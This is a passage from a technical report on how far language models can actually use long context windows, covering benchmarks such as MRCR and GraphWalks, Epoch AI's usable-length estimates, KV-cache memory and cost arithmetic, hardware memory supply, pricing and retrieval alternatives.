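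Xiong and colleagues found that having plenty of long texts in the training data was not the key to good performance, and that the quality of the data often mattered more than the length. This is a reason to worry less about the shortage of long texts, but their experiments used contexts of 32,768 tokens, which is shorter than many ordinary books.

People who want windows of several million tokens would mostly fill them with collections such as a company's code, years of email, or the record of an automated agent's work. Each kind of material could have its own curve of loss against context length. A file unrelated to the current task barely improves the model's predictions, even if loss falls smoothly over the length of a novel. The law failed for images, so there is little reason to expect the exponent for Wikipedia articles to hold for an agent's log.

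### What the average conceals

Average loss can fall smoothly even when the loss on individual tokens falls in steps. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens through more than 110 training runs, with models of up to six billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. A typical token's loss stayed nearly flat, fell sharply over a short stretch of training, and then levelled off. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and used the curve's midpoint to mark when the model learned to predict that token.

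The drops had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in when they occurred. Many came early and fewer came later, with their number following an approximate power law. Adding up the drops reproduced the smooth curve of average loss. The same was true when the researchers varied the amount of training data or the size of the model, but they did not vary the context length.

A separate test used artificial arithmetic problems, with easy and hard ones equally common. The average loss fell in a nearly straight line, with no clear power law. So the familiar power-law curve depends on natural language having many easy patterns and a long tail of hard ones.

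Henighan and colleagues had seemingly found the opposite. The loss on individual images fell smoothly as models grew, and a quick check on passages of text showed the same pattern. But the loss on each image is an average over about 3,000 tokens, and a passage also contains many tokens, so averaging would hide any steps in the loss on single tokens.

The curve of loss against context could also be made of steps, though this is an open question. If a character appears on page 3 of a book and returns on page 400, the model's chance of predicting the name might hardly change as the context grows from 10 pages to 390, and then jump once the context includes page 3. Wang and colleagues found that tokens a model can predict well only with a long context are learned later in training. But their category for the longest contexts began at 256 tokens, far less than a modern context window.

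The improvement may therefore be concentrated in a few tokens. The illustrative average gain of 0.0125 nats between one million and ten million tokens could mean that every token becomes about 1 per cent more probable, a change nobody would notice. It could also mean that one token in 200 goes from a probability of 8 per cent to near certainty while the others stay the same. If those tokens are the names, figures and definitions that a user cares about, the same average gain would matter a great deal.

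*Short-Context Dominance* (2025) finds that in about 80 to 90 per cent of cases a model needs only the last 32 to 96 tokens to predict the next one correctly and confidently. The same pattern appeared in government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. But *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* finds that in almost every test, doubling the context made more than 40 per cent of tokens easier to predict, even at lengths of thousands of tokens. Each doubling also made a smaller share of tokens harder to predict. These findings are compatible, because a model that is already confident about a token after 96 tokens of context may still raise its probability slightly after 10,000.

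Average loss is therefore a weak guide to how well a model uses distant text. *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context* compared two mixtures of training data that produced similar loss, but the resulting models differed substantially in how well they could retrieve a fact from a long input. Qiu cites LongPPL, a measure that focuses on the tokens that depend on distant text, and reports that it predicts scores on long-context tests more reliably than ordinary perplexity.

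A low average loss is some evidence of ability, and even tiny improvements in it can matter. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to classify pictures, larger models kept doing better, even at sizes where the loss on predicting pixels had almost stopped falling. The last small part of the loss apparently contained a good deal of information about what was in the picture. The experiment varied model size, not context length, so it supports the hope that small gains from longer contexts are valuable but doesn't test it.

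Measuring task performance directly avoids the problem. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) tests the formula by Montgomery and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which performance levels off as the prompt grows. The researchers fitted the formula to prompts of up to 10,000 tokens and used it to predict scores on longer ones. The errors were 0.017 for arithmetic reasoning, 0.067 for common-sense reasoning and 0.006 for translation. For a prompt of fixed length, models with longer windows did slightly worse at common-sense reasoning and translation, and the researchers suspect that the training data developers use to extend the window is the cause.

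## How much of a long context models can use

The most direct way to measure usable context is to give a model the same kind of task at several input lengths and see where its accuracy drops. The result depends a lot on the task. The best model could use about 877,000 tokens on a measure that Epoch AI devised in 2025. The same model scored above 80 per cent only at 8,000 tokens on a harder version of one of the tests behind that measure.

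### The main tests

Needle in a Haystack is the simplest test. The tester puts one fact (the needle) somewhere in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model about it. The question usually repeats words from the needle, so the model can find the answer by matching words. Leading models get nearly perfect scores.

RULER, a set of tests that Nvidia researchers released in 2024, adds harder tasks. Some use texts with several needles. In others, the model has to follow a chain of definitions scattered through the text (A equals 7, B equals A, C equals B) or find the words that occur most often.

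NoLiMa removes the words that the question and the needle have in common. One of its needles is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum", and the question is which character has been to Helsinki, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) reports that about 72 per cent of the items need such outside knowledge. A model can therefore answer wrongly because it doesn't know a fact, even if it found the needle.

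MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) tests whether a model can tell similar passages apart. For example, in a conversation as long as several novels, a user might ask for hundreds of pieces of writing, including eight different poems about otters, and then ask for the fifth of those poems again, word for word. The model has to find the otter poems and keep track of their order. Versions of the test have two, four or eight of these similar passages, called needles. The score measures how closely the model's text matches the right passage on average, so 76 per cent doesn't mean that the model got 76 per cent of the questions right.

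Fiction.liveBench tests how well models understand stories. When Epoch AI used it, its longest inputs were 192,000 tokens.

### Chroma's study of simple tasks

The report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber has the same title as Lee's article on context rot but is a separate work. All three work at Chroma, which makes a database for finding documents relevant to a query. Chroma benefits if people conclude that long contexts are unreliable, though it has published its code so that others can repeat the tests.

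Hong and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in July 2025. Many long-context tests get harder as they get longer, which makes it difficult to tell whether length or difficulty caused a drop in accuracy. In their main experiments, they avoided this problem by keeping the question and the needle (the passage containing the answer) the same and changing only the amount of irrelevant text around them.

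The researchers wrote eight answers, or "needles", to the question "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" Some were worded much like the question and others less so. They hid the needles in a collection of essays by the investor Paul Graham, then did the same with a question about scientific papers. They tested each combination at eight input lengths, with the needle in eleven positions. On short inputs, the better models handled even the needles that were worded less like the question. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew, and fell faster when the needle had less in common with the question. The needle's position made no notable difference.

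Adding one similar but wrong sentence, such as one about the best writing tip from a college *professor*, reduced accuracy. Adding four reduced it further, and the effect was larger in longer texts. More surprisingly, all 18 models did better when the filler sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. The researchers have no definite explanation, but the result means that a test's score depends partly on what the tester used as filler.

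In a more realistic experiment, models answered 306 questions about a user's past chats. They received either the full history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly answered that the history didn't give the dates of two events. Letting models reason before answering improved their scores at both lengths but didn't close the gap.

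In the simplest task, models copied a text of one word repeated up to 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in it. Every model became less accurate as the text got longer. When Qwen3-8B had to copy 5,000 words that were nearly all "golden", it began to write about taking a break and going to the beach. Because the output is as long as the input, some errors may come from writing a long text rather than from reading one.

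All these models have since been replaced, and the study doesn't explain why performance falls. But in its tests, performance began to fall long before the window was full. GPT-4.1 accepts a million tokens but did worse with 113,000 than with 300, so a longer window would not have helped.

### Epoch AI's 80 per cent length

Epoch AI calculated each model's 80 per cent length from two tests, Fiction.liveBench and the two-needle version of MRCR. For each model and test it fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of the input length:

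accuracy = a − b · log₁₀ n

Here n is the number of tokens, and b is the accuracy lost each time the input grows tenfold. Epoch AI then solved for the length at which accuracy equals 80 per cent and averaged the results from the two tests.

A model's usable context length is very sensitive to small changes in accuracy. Suppose that a context counts as usable if the model scores at least 80 per cent. A model that scores 95 per cent at 1,000 tokens and loses 5 points with every tenfold increase in length can use one million tokens. If it loses 7.5 points each time instead, it can use only 100,000. If a new version still loses 5 points each time but scores 5 points higher than the original at every length, its usable context is ten times as long.

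The results had little to do with the size of the window, as these examples from Epoch AI's table show.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | 80 per cent length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 10,000,000 | 464 |
| Qwen Turbo | 1,000,000 | 57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000,000 | 2,434 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 200,000 | 125,941 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, version of 5 June 2025 | 1,000,000 | 876,930 |

By this measure, Llama 4 Scout's usable context was about a page of text. Although o3's context window was one-fiftieth the size of Scout's, its usable context was about 270 times as long.

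Epoch AI fitted a time trend to these lengths, as it had to context windows, and found growth of 3,000x a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 200x to 20,000x. The annual rate is extrapolated from less than nine months of data (September 2024 to June 2025), which is partly why the interval is so wide.

Epoch AI also extrapolated some of the lengths, because Fiction.liveBench stopped at 192,000 tokens, where a few models still scored above 80 per cent. The highest value, 877,000 tokens, strongly affects the trend. Fitting the same line to the 30 models that Epoch AI marked for this trend gives growth of about 2,900x a year with that value and about 1,400x without it.

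Missing scores add to the uncertainty. Only 30 models had results on both tests. For the others, Epoch AI estimated the missing length from the model's length on the other test, using a relationship that explained 37 per cent of the variation. Individual values can also be erratic. Two releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same date in their names, 25 March, have 80 per cent lengths of about 123,000 and 14,000 tokens. The shared date suggests they were nearly the same model, so most of this ninefold difference could be noise.

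The choice of two needles matters even more. Epoch AI chose the two-needle version because more models had scores on it and the scores were more spread out. With eight needles, even the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded 80 per cent only at 8,000 tokens, less than a hundredth of the 877,000 in the table. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the model could use nearly all of its million-token window.

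Models have improved on the eight-needle test since then. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than 90 per cent on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. That is 32 times the length Gemini 2.5 Pro had managed eight months earlier, a growth rate of about 175x a year, which is slightly below the low end of Epoch AI's interval. The comparison is rough because OpenAI, which publishes the test, corrected it between the two results. Still, usable context on this task grew quickly while the longest windows at the leading laboratories did not grow.

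### Eight needles at one million tokens

The current version of the test, MRCR v2, became the usual way to compare models with million-token windows. The best-known result comes from the launch of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic presented as a marked improvement on context rot. Opus 4.6 scored 76 per cent at one million tokens, against 18.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic called this "a qualitative shift" in usable context, according to Buntz (2026) in *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window*.

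The table combines figures from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 (the test report published with the model) with figures from secondary sources. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* repeats scores that it attributes to Anthropic. The results for Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released two months after Opus 4.6, come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 2* (2026) and the technology site All Things How.

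| Model | Score at 256,000 tokens (%) | Score at one million tokens (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8 | 18.5 | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.4 | 24.5 | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.5 | 32.6 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.9 | | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9 | 78.3 | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | | 65.1 | AI Insight Log |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | | 25.9 | AI Insight Log |
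| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | 36.6 | Mowshowitz, AI Insight Log |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | 32.2 | All Things How |

The inputs labeled "one million tokens" range from 524,000 to 1,024,000 tokens. Some exceeded the limit for Anthropic's customers, so Anthropic ran them with an internal setting. Opus 4.6's score on the inputs within the limit differed by less than one percentage point from its score on the whole group.

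The settings also differ, but this hardly affects the comparison between Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5. In the table, both could use up to 64,000 tokens to reason before answering. The 76 per cent in the launch announcement comes from another mode, adaptive thinking, in which Opus 4.6 adjusts how much it reasons. With matched settings, Opus 4.6 scored 78.3 per cent and Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5 per cent, which is slightly more favourable to Opus than the comparison Anthropic advertised.

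Anthropic took the scores for the Google models and GPT-5.2 from Context Arena, an independent site. Buntz reports that Google's own figure for Gemini 3 Pro at one million tokens was 26.3 per cent, close to Context Arena's 24.5. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.2 at 256,000 tokens was 70.0 per cent. The developers' figures therefore differ from the outside ones by a few points, far too little to explain Opus 4.6's lead, although Anthropic ran the tests of its own models.

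### A jump in ability or a threshold in the test

The increase from 18.5 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 to 78.3 per cent for Opus 4.6 could partly reflect model size. Sonnet 4.5 was a smaller model, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* points out, and Opus 4.6 was the first Opus model with a million-token window. But Sonnet 4.6, the direct successor of Sonnet 4.5, reportedly scored 65.1 per cent, so most of the improvement also appeared in the smaller line.

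A model that found all eight poems about otters and copied one at random would choose the right one an eighth of the time, so it would score 12.5 per cent on average, plus some credit when the wrong poem shared text with the right one. Sonnet 4.5 scored close to that level at both lengths, and it did worse at 256,000 tokens than at one million, so it apparently struggled with the task itself rather than the length of the input. Opus 4.6's lead is also larger at 256,000 tokens (81 points) than at one million (60 points). Much of the difference between the two models was therefore in their ability to do this task at all.

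A test like this can also make a gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a model must register all eight poems correctly to answer, and it registers each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of success is then p⁸.

| Reliability for each poem (p) | Chance of success (p⁸) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 17% |
| 85% | 27% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 97% | 78% |

On this simple model, the increase from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6 corresponds to p rising from about 81 to 97 per cent. That is much less dramatic, but the error rate on each poem still fell by a factor of about six, so the threshold can't account for all of the improvement.

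Results on a different test, GraphWalks, help to separate the two explanations. GraphWalks fills the context window with a network of points that have meaningless names. The model is given one point and must list either the points exactly a certain number of steps away (a breadth-first search) or the points that lead directly to it (its parents). An answer that misses a point still gets partial credit, so there is less of a threshold. Anthropic reports one score for a set of 200 problems and another for the half that are about 256,000 tokens long. Subtraction gives the scores for the other half, which are about a million tokens long.

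| GraphWalks task | Input (tokens) | Sonnet 4.5 (%) | Opus 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 256,000 | 44.9 | 61.5 |
| Breadth-first search | one million | 6.3 | 20.9 |
| Parents | 256,000 | 81.0 | 95.1 |
| Parents | one million | 19.4 | 47.1 |

Opus 4.6 scores 14 to 28 points higher on every line. This is strong evidence that its ability to use long contexts improved, but by less than its MRCR scores suggest.

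The improvement also looks more gradual when competing models are included, at least at 256,000 tokens, where Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had already closed much of the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. At one million tokens, no other model in Anthropic's comparison had scored above 33 per cent. Buntz notes that Google reported 77 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro at 128,000 tokens, about the same as Opus 4.6 scored at one million. Opus 4.6 therefore extended the usable context at that level of accuracy about eightfold in three months, which is fast but within the range of Epoch AI's trend.

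### Why Opus 4.7 scored lower

At one million tokens, Opus 4.7 scored less than half as high as Opus 4.6, even though it was better at most other things, including programming. Mowshowitz suggests that the cause is reasoning. As he understands it, Opus 4.6 used a very large reasoning budget, while Opus 4.7 has only adaptive thinking and doesn't let users set a fixed budget. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a post on a site for programmers, adds that Anthropic acknowledges Opus 4.6 with 64,000 tokens of reasoning beats Opus 4.7 at finding multiple needles.

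Extra reasoning can make a large difference. Epoch AI's table lists some models a second time, with a label that seems to mean they were allowed 8,000 tokens for reasoning. In these second entries, the 80 per cent length rises from about 2,600 to 13,500 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 18,400 to 142,000 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

But adaptive thinking alone can't be the explanation, because Anthropic also tested Opus 4.6 in that mode, at maximum effort. It scored 93.0 per cent at 256,000 tokens and 76.0 per cent at one million, nearly the same as with a fixed budget. If adaptive thinking is part of the explanation, Opus 4.7 must reason less than Opus 4.6 did on this kind of problem, or less effectively. Mowshowitz thinks Opus 4.6 did reason for longer where Opus 4.7 falls short, and he connects the change to Anthropic's need to conserve computing power.

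Opus 4.7's new tokenizer can explain very little of the fall. It turns the same text into up to 35 per cent more tokens, according to All Things How, but Opus 4.7 did worse at 256,000 tokens than Opus 4.6 did at one million, which is about four times as many.

Opus 4.7 got worse at some tasks that involve long inputs, but not all. Mowshowitz reports that it scored 58.6 per cent on the breadth-first search in GraphWalks, for inputs of 256,000 to one million tokens. Opus 4.6 scored 41.2 per cent on what appears to be the same set. A customer quoted in Anthropic's launch announcement said Opus 4.7 had the most consistent long-context performance of any model the customer had tested, though companies select favourable quotations for such announcements.

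So usable context can shrink on one task and grow on another from one release to the next. A trend line through the best score at each date would hide the decline, because it would include Opus 4.6's result and leave out Opus 4.7's. The choice of published tests can hide it too. The long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) covered GraphWalks, on which Opus 4.7 had improved, but not MRCR, on which its score had fallen.

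### Reasoning over the whole input

Retrieval tests leave out most of what people hope to do with a long context. A lawyer who asks where a contract deals with termination needs only one passage, but checking whether any two clauses contradict each other requires the model to relate many passages, none of which is labelled as relevant. A contract with 1,000 clauses has 499,500 pairs that might conflict.

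GraphWalks comes closer to this, since the model has to combine connections from all over the input. At one million tokens, Opus 4.6 scored 78 per cent on MRCR but only about 21 per cent on the GraphWalks breadth-first search. Hong and colleagues point out that a longer input in GraphWalks also means a larger network to search, so part of that difference comes from difficulty rather than length. They mention two other tests that go beyond finding a passage. In Latent List, the model works out the result of a fixed number of operations on a Python list, which are scattered among irrelevant code. Irrelevant operations that cancel each other out cause more errors than harmless print statements do. AbsenceBench requires the model to notice that a piece of text is missing, so matching words doesn't help, and performance on it also falls with length.

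None of these tests closely resembles reading a novel or a company's correspondence, and a model's rank on an artificial test may not carry over. One user quoted by Mowshowitz asks every new model to discuss the same long unpublished story, in which several characters lie to each other or are confused. The first model to understand the story consistently was Opus 4.7, which had done so badly on MRCR. This is a single anecdote, and the story is only about 40,000 tokens (160 kilobytes) long.

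## What long contexts cost, and what developers do instead

A longer context costs more to serve, even when the model uses it well. With full attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the memory for the KV cache and the arithmetic for the comparisons both grow with context length. Both can be calculated from a model's dimensions, which most leading laboratories keep secret. Meta published the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, so this 2024 model is a convenient example.

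### Memory and arithmetic per token

Within each layer of a transformer, attention runs as many parallel operations, or heads, which can pick up different relationships between words. For each token, the cache holds a key and a value in every layer for every KV head. The memory needed is therefore

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value, and the head size is how many numbers each one contains. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and 8 KV heads of size 128, and each number normally takes two bytes:

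2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes

That is about 0.52 MB per token, and a token represents roughly four characters of text. A million tokens take up 516 GB, more than six of Nvidia's H100 chips can hold at 80 GB each.

The formula's results are close to published estimates. For 100 million tokens it gives 645 H100s, compared with 638 in Magic's announcement. For the smaller Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, it gives 84 GB at 256,000 tokens. Understanding AI's *Why large language models struggle with long contexts* reports that the start-up AI21 estimated 80 GB.

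The arithmetic has a fixed part and a part that grows. For each new token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 810 billion operations, however long the context is. Attention adds work for each earlier token. In every layer, the model compares the new token with the earlier token's key and then adds in a share of its value. Each of these steps takes a multiplication and an addition for each of the 16,384 numbers in the layer's width. The extra work per earlier token is

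4 × 16,384 × 126 ≈ 8.26 million operations

Dividing 810 billion by 8.26 million gives about 98,000. Beyond that many tokens, attention takes more arithmetic than everything else in the model.

| Context (tokens) | KV cache | Attention operations per new token | Total work compared with an empty context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.2 GB | 0.08 trillion | 1.1x |
| 98,000 | 51 GB | 0.81 trillion | 2x |
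| 1,000,000 | 516 GB | 8.3 trillion | 11x |
| 10,000,000 | 5.2 TB | 83 trillion | 103x |

These figures are for a single new token. To read a whole prompt, the model does this work for every token in it, and the average token has half the prompt before it. Attention therefore takes about 4.13 million × n² operations for a prompt of n tokens. A ten-million-token prompt takes 100 times as much attention work as a one-million-token prompt, and about 85 times as much work overall.

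### The same calculation for a 2026 model

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek designed its V4 models to reduce these numbers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models with one-million-token windows, whose parameters anyone can download. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. The fixed part of its arithmetic therefore takes about 98 billion operations per token, an eighth of Llama's.

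DeepSeek puts the cache at about 2 per cent of what a common design would need at a million tokens. The common design has 8 KV heads of size 128 and two bytes per number, exactly as in Llama 3.1 405B. The number of layers also matters. DeepSeek-V3, from which V4 inherits much of its design, has 61, and for a model of that depth the formula gives

2 × 61 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 249,856 bytes per token

or 250 GB at a million tokens. Two per cent of that is 5 GB, about a hundredth of what Llama needs. Even at ten million tokens, a cache that kept growing at this rate would take 50 GB, as much as Llama's at 98,000.

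Most of the saving comes from storing one compressed entry for a group of tokens instead of one for each token. The hundredfold difference overstates DeepSeek's recent progress, since its previous model, V3.2, already had a compact cache. DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10 per cent of V3.2's cache and 27 per cent of its arithmetic per token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model released in September that reduces other terms in the formula by sharing the cache between layers and storing the main part of it at four bits per number.

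A single modern chip can hold many 5 GB caches, so cache memory is a poor explanation for V4's one-million-token limit, although it is a good one for a model built like Llama.

### Memory per scale-up domain

A large model and its users' caches can be spread over a scale-up domain, a group of chips with links fast enough to serve one model as if they were a single large chip. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, compares hardware by the total high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in such a domain. HBM is the fast, expensive memory attached to AI chips.

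Part of the memory has to hold the model's parameters. The last column of the table shows how many tokens of Llama 3.1 405B context would fit, across all users, if half the memory were left for caches. The figures for the Vera Rubin and Helios racks come from Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*.

| System | Chips | Memory | Llama context in half the memory |
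|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 server | 8 | 0.64 TB | 0.6 million tokens |
| Nvidia B200 server | 8 | 1.44 TB | 1.4 million |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 14 TB | 14 million |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 20.7 TB | 20 million |
| AMD Helios | 72 | 31 TB | 30 million |
| Google Ironwood, smallest pod | 256 | 50 TB | 48 million |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra, as planned | 144 | 147 TB | 142 million |

Memory per domain would grow about 100-fold in the three years between the B200 servers of early 2025 and a Rubin Ultra rack in 2028, or 4.7x a year. That is very fast for hardware, but Epoch AI's trend of 30x a year would multiply windows 27,000-fold over the same period. Windows could grow faster than memory for a while because they started so short. At Llama's rate, the 32,768 tokens that GPT-4 accepted in mid-2023 would take only 17 GB, while a window of a million tokens leaves much less memory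 to spare.

The 4.7x figure is also a trend fitted to a few large jumps. Most of the memory growth between the B200 server and the GB200 rack came from linking 72 chips instead of eight, which Nvidia can't repeat every year. From the GB200 to the Vera Rubin rack, which has the same number of chips, memory grew by only about half.

More memory hasn't produced longer windows so far. The memory in Nvidia's largest domain grew 14-fold between the B200 server and the Vera Rubin rack, while the longest windows at the leading laboratories stayed the same or shrank. Developers can also use added memory for larger models and more users. Nesov argues in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that serving costs depend mostly on the parameters a model uses for each token and on the KV cache, and only slightly on the total number of parameters. If so, a developer with more memory can fill much of it with a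 larger model at little extra cost per token.

Long contexts use memory that could serve other users. A Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of memory. Llama's parameters take up 0.8 TB, which leaves room for 38 conversations of a million tokens each or about 3,850 of 10,000. To produce one new token for every user, the chips have to read nearly everything in memory, which takes about 15 milliseconds in both cases at the rack's combined speed of 1,400 TB a second. So in the same time, the rack produces a hundred times as many tokens when contexts are short. This difference in cost per token is behind Pope's claim that windows have levelled off.

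### Nvidia's roadmap and the memory shortage

The planned 147 TB began to look doubtful in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* reports that in March Nvidia showed a Rubin Ultra chip package with 1 TB of memory and planned to put 144 of them in each rack from 2027. In July, the research firm SemiAnalysis said that the rack had been delayed to 2028 by manufacturing problems with a large circuit board inside it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) adds that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap made of two smaller racks after its largest customers objected. If that is right, the largest Rubin Ultra domain in 2027 will have no more than 72 chips, the number in current racks. Nvidia replied, "Our roadmap is intact", but did not say which roadmap it meant.

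The chip itself may also have less memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* summarises a report by The Information that Nvidia has tested versions with 192 GB and 256 GB. Both have less than the ordinary Rubin chip's 288 GB. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, reports a move from 12-layer memory stacks to eight-layer ones.

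With 144 packages of 192 or 256 GB, the rack would hold 28 to 37 TB, and growth since early 2025 would be about 2.7x to 2.9x a year instead of 4.7x. With only 72 packages, it would hold 14 to 18 TB, less than the Vera Rubin rack. Nvidia hasn't announced any of these versions, and it may test a design without selling it.

The reason given for the cuts is a shortage of HBM. The three main manufacturers have sold all they can make through 2027, according to the same Tom's Hardware article, and the head of one of them, SK Hynix, expects supply to remain tight until 2030. Nvidia has also had to lower the speed of the memory in its current generation from 22 to 19.2 TB a second per chip, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. Memory speed matters as much as capacity for long contexts, and this reduction makes reading the cache take about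 15 per cent longer.

Google's hardware depends less on Nvidia's plans. According to Nesov, even the smallest pods of its Ironwood chips already have 50 TB of memory. Yet Google offers half the context window it offered in 2024, which again suggests that memory capacity doesn't determine the length.

Developers can also get around the shortage by keeping caches in cheaper memory. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* describes a 1.8 TB-per-second link that lets the chips move cached context into ordinary memory and fetch it back later. At that speed, a million-token Llama cache takes about 0.3 seconds to return, which a user coming back to a conversation wouldn't notice. But a model that had to fetch the whole cache for every new token would write only three or four tokens a second, so full attention still needs the fast memory during generation. Sparse attention is better suited to slower storage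 because it can read a small part of the cache for each token.

### What developers charge

From 2024, developers passed some of the cost on to customers by charging higher prices for long prompts. Willison recorded several of these prices, in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Surcharge begins at | Input price | Output price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 128,000 tokens | $3.50, then $7 | |
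| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 200,000 | $1.25, then $2.50 | $10, then $15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August 2025) | 200,000 | $3, then $6 | $15, then $22.50 |

In all three cases, the input price doubles for the entire prompt once it passes the threshold. In April 2025, Willison sent Gemini a prompt of 202,680 tokens. The paid version would have charged about 51 cents for that input, and cutting 2,700 tokens would have halved the charge.

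Doubling the per-token price for long prompts seems too little to cover the cost of full attention. For a model built like Llama 3.1 405B, reading a million-token prompt takes about six times as much arithmetic per token as reading a short one. Developers may use designs that are cheaper to run, or they may recover the cost from customers whose prompts barely pass the threshold for the higher price, but prices alone aren't enough to tell which.

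When Anthropic dropped its long-context surcharge in March 2026, Google still charged more for Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000 tokens, and OpenAI charged more for GPT-5.4 above 272,000. Tokens late in a long context may still cost Anthropic more to process, even though it no longer charges extra for them. Even at a flat rate, a million tokens cost the customer 100 times as much as 10,000.

According to Epoch AI, cost kept Google DeepMind from releasing the ten-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. These figures give an idea of that cost. At the $7 rate, one full prompt would have cost the customer $70. If the price had risen in proportion to the computation required by a model like Llama, it would have been nearly $600. Gemini's design is secret, so the second figure is only a rough estimate, but few customers would have paid either price often.

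Context caching reduces the cost of asking several questions about the same long document, because the provider stores the processed prompt and reuses it. Google introduced it for Gemini 1.5 Pro at half the usual price per prompt, plus $4.50 an hour for each million tokens stored. For a million-token document at $7 per million tokens, each question saved $3.50, so caching saved money overall from the second question in an hour. Caching matters most for agents, programs that use a model to work through a task in many steps, resending the accumulated record at each one. Without it, 100 steps with a full million-token window would have cost $600 in input at Claude Sonnet 4's long-prompt price.

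New hardware is making all tokens cheaper. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that early samples of the Vera Rubin rack ran one DeepSeek model with five times the performance per dollar of the GB200 rack. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that token prices had fallen by nearly 60 per cent since May (*Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips*, Observer, 2026). She also said that customers were renewing rentals of much older chips at up to twice the original rate. Computing power is therefore still scarce, and a developer that uses more of it for long contexts has less to sell to other customers.

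### Retrieval

The cheapest way to handle a long text is to leave most of it out of the context window. In retrieval-augmented generation, software splits a collection of documents into passages, searches for those most relevant to the user's question, and puts only those in the context. To find them, the software often converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

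Retrieval can improve answers as well as lower the price. In the Chroma experiment on chat histories, every model did better with the roughly 300 relevant tokens than with the full 113,000. But Chroma's researchers selected the relevant tokens themselves, so the result shows how well retrieval works when the search makes no mistakes. *The Ultra-Long Context Paradox* (Zhang, 2026) says that in tasks that involve only finding information, real systems that retrieve 16,000 tokens often beat a model that receives all 128,000.

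Understanding AI describes how a complicated or confusing question may lead the search to the wrong documents, so that the model gives a wrong answer. Other questions can't be answered from a few passages. A medical researcher looking for trends in tens of thousands of patient records needs a little information from each one, so retrieving a few records isn't enough.

### Sub-agents and recursive calls

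When the whole text matters, a developer can divide it among several copies of the model. A main agent gives each sub-agent a part of the task and an empty context window, and each sub-agent returns a short report. Ten sub-agents that read 100,000 tokens each make about a tenth as many comparisons as one model that reads a million, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length.

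The comparisons that sub-agents miss can be the important ones. In the earlier example of a contract with 1,000 clauses, ten sub-agents that each read 100 clauses can compare only 49,500 of the 499,500 pairs that might conflict. The main agent can find conflicts among the other 450,000 pairs only if the sub-agents' reports happen to mention both clauses.

*Recursive Language Models*, a paper by Alex Zhang, Kraska and Khattab that Zhang cites, describes a more flexible form of the division. The full text stays in storage outside the window, and the model writes code that can search for a word or cut out a section, then call the model again on the result. These calls can make further calls. The stored text can therefore be much longer than any window, and the model can always go back to the original.

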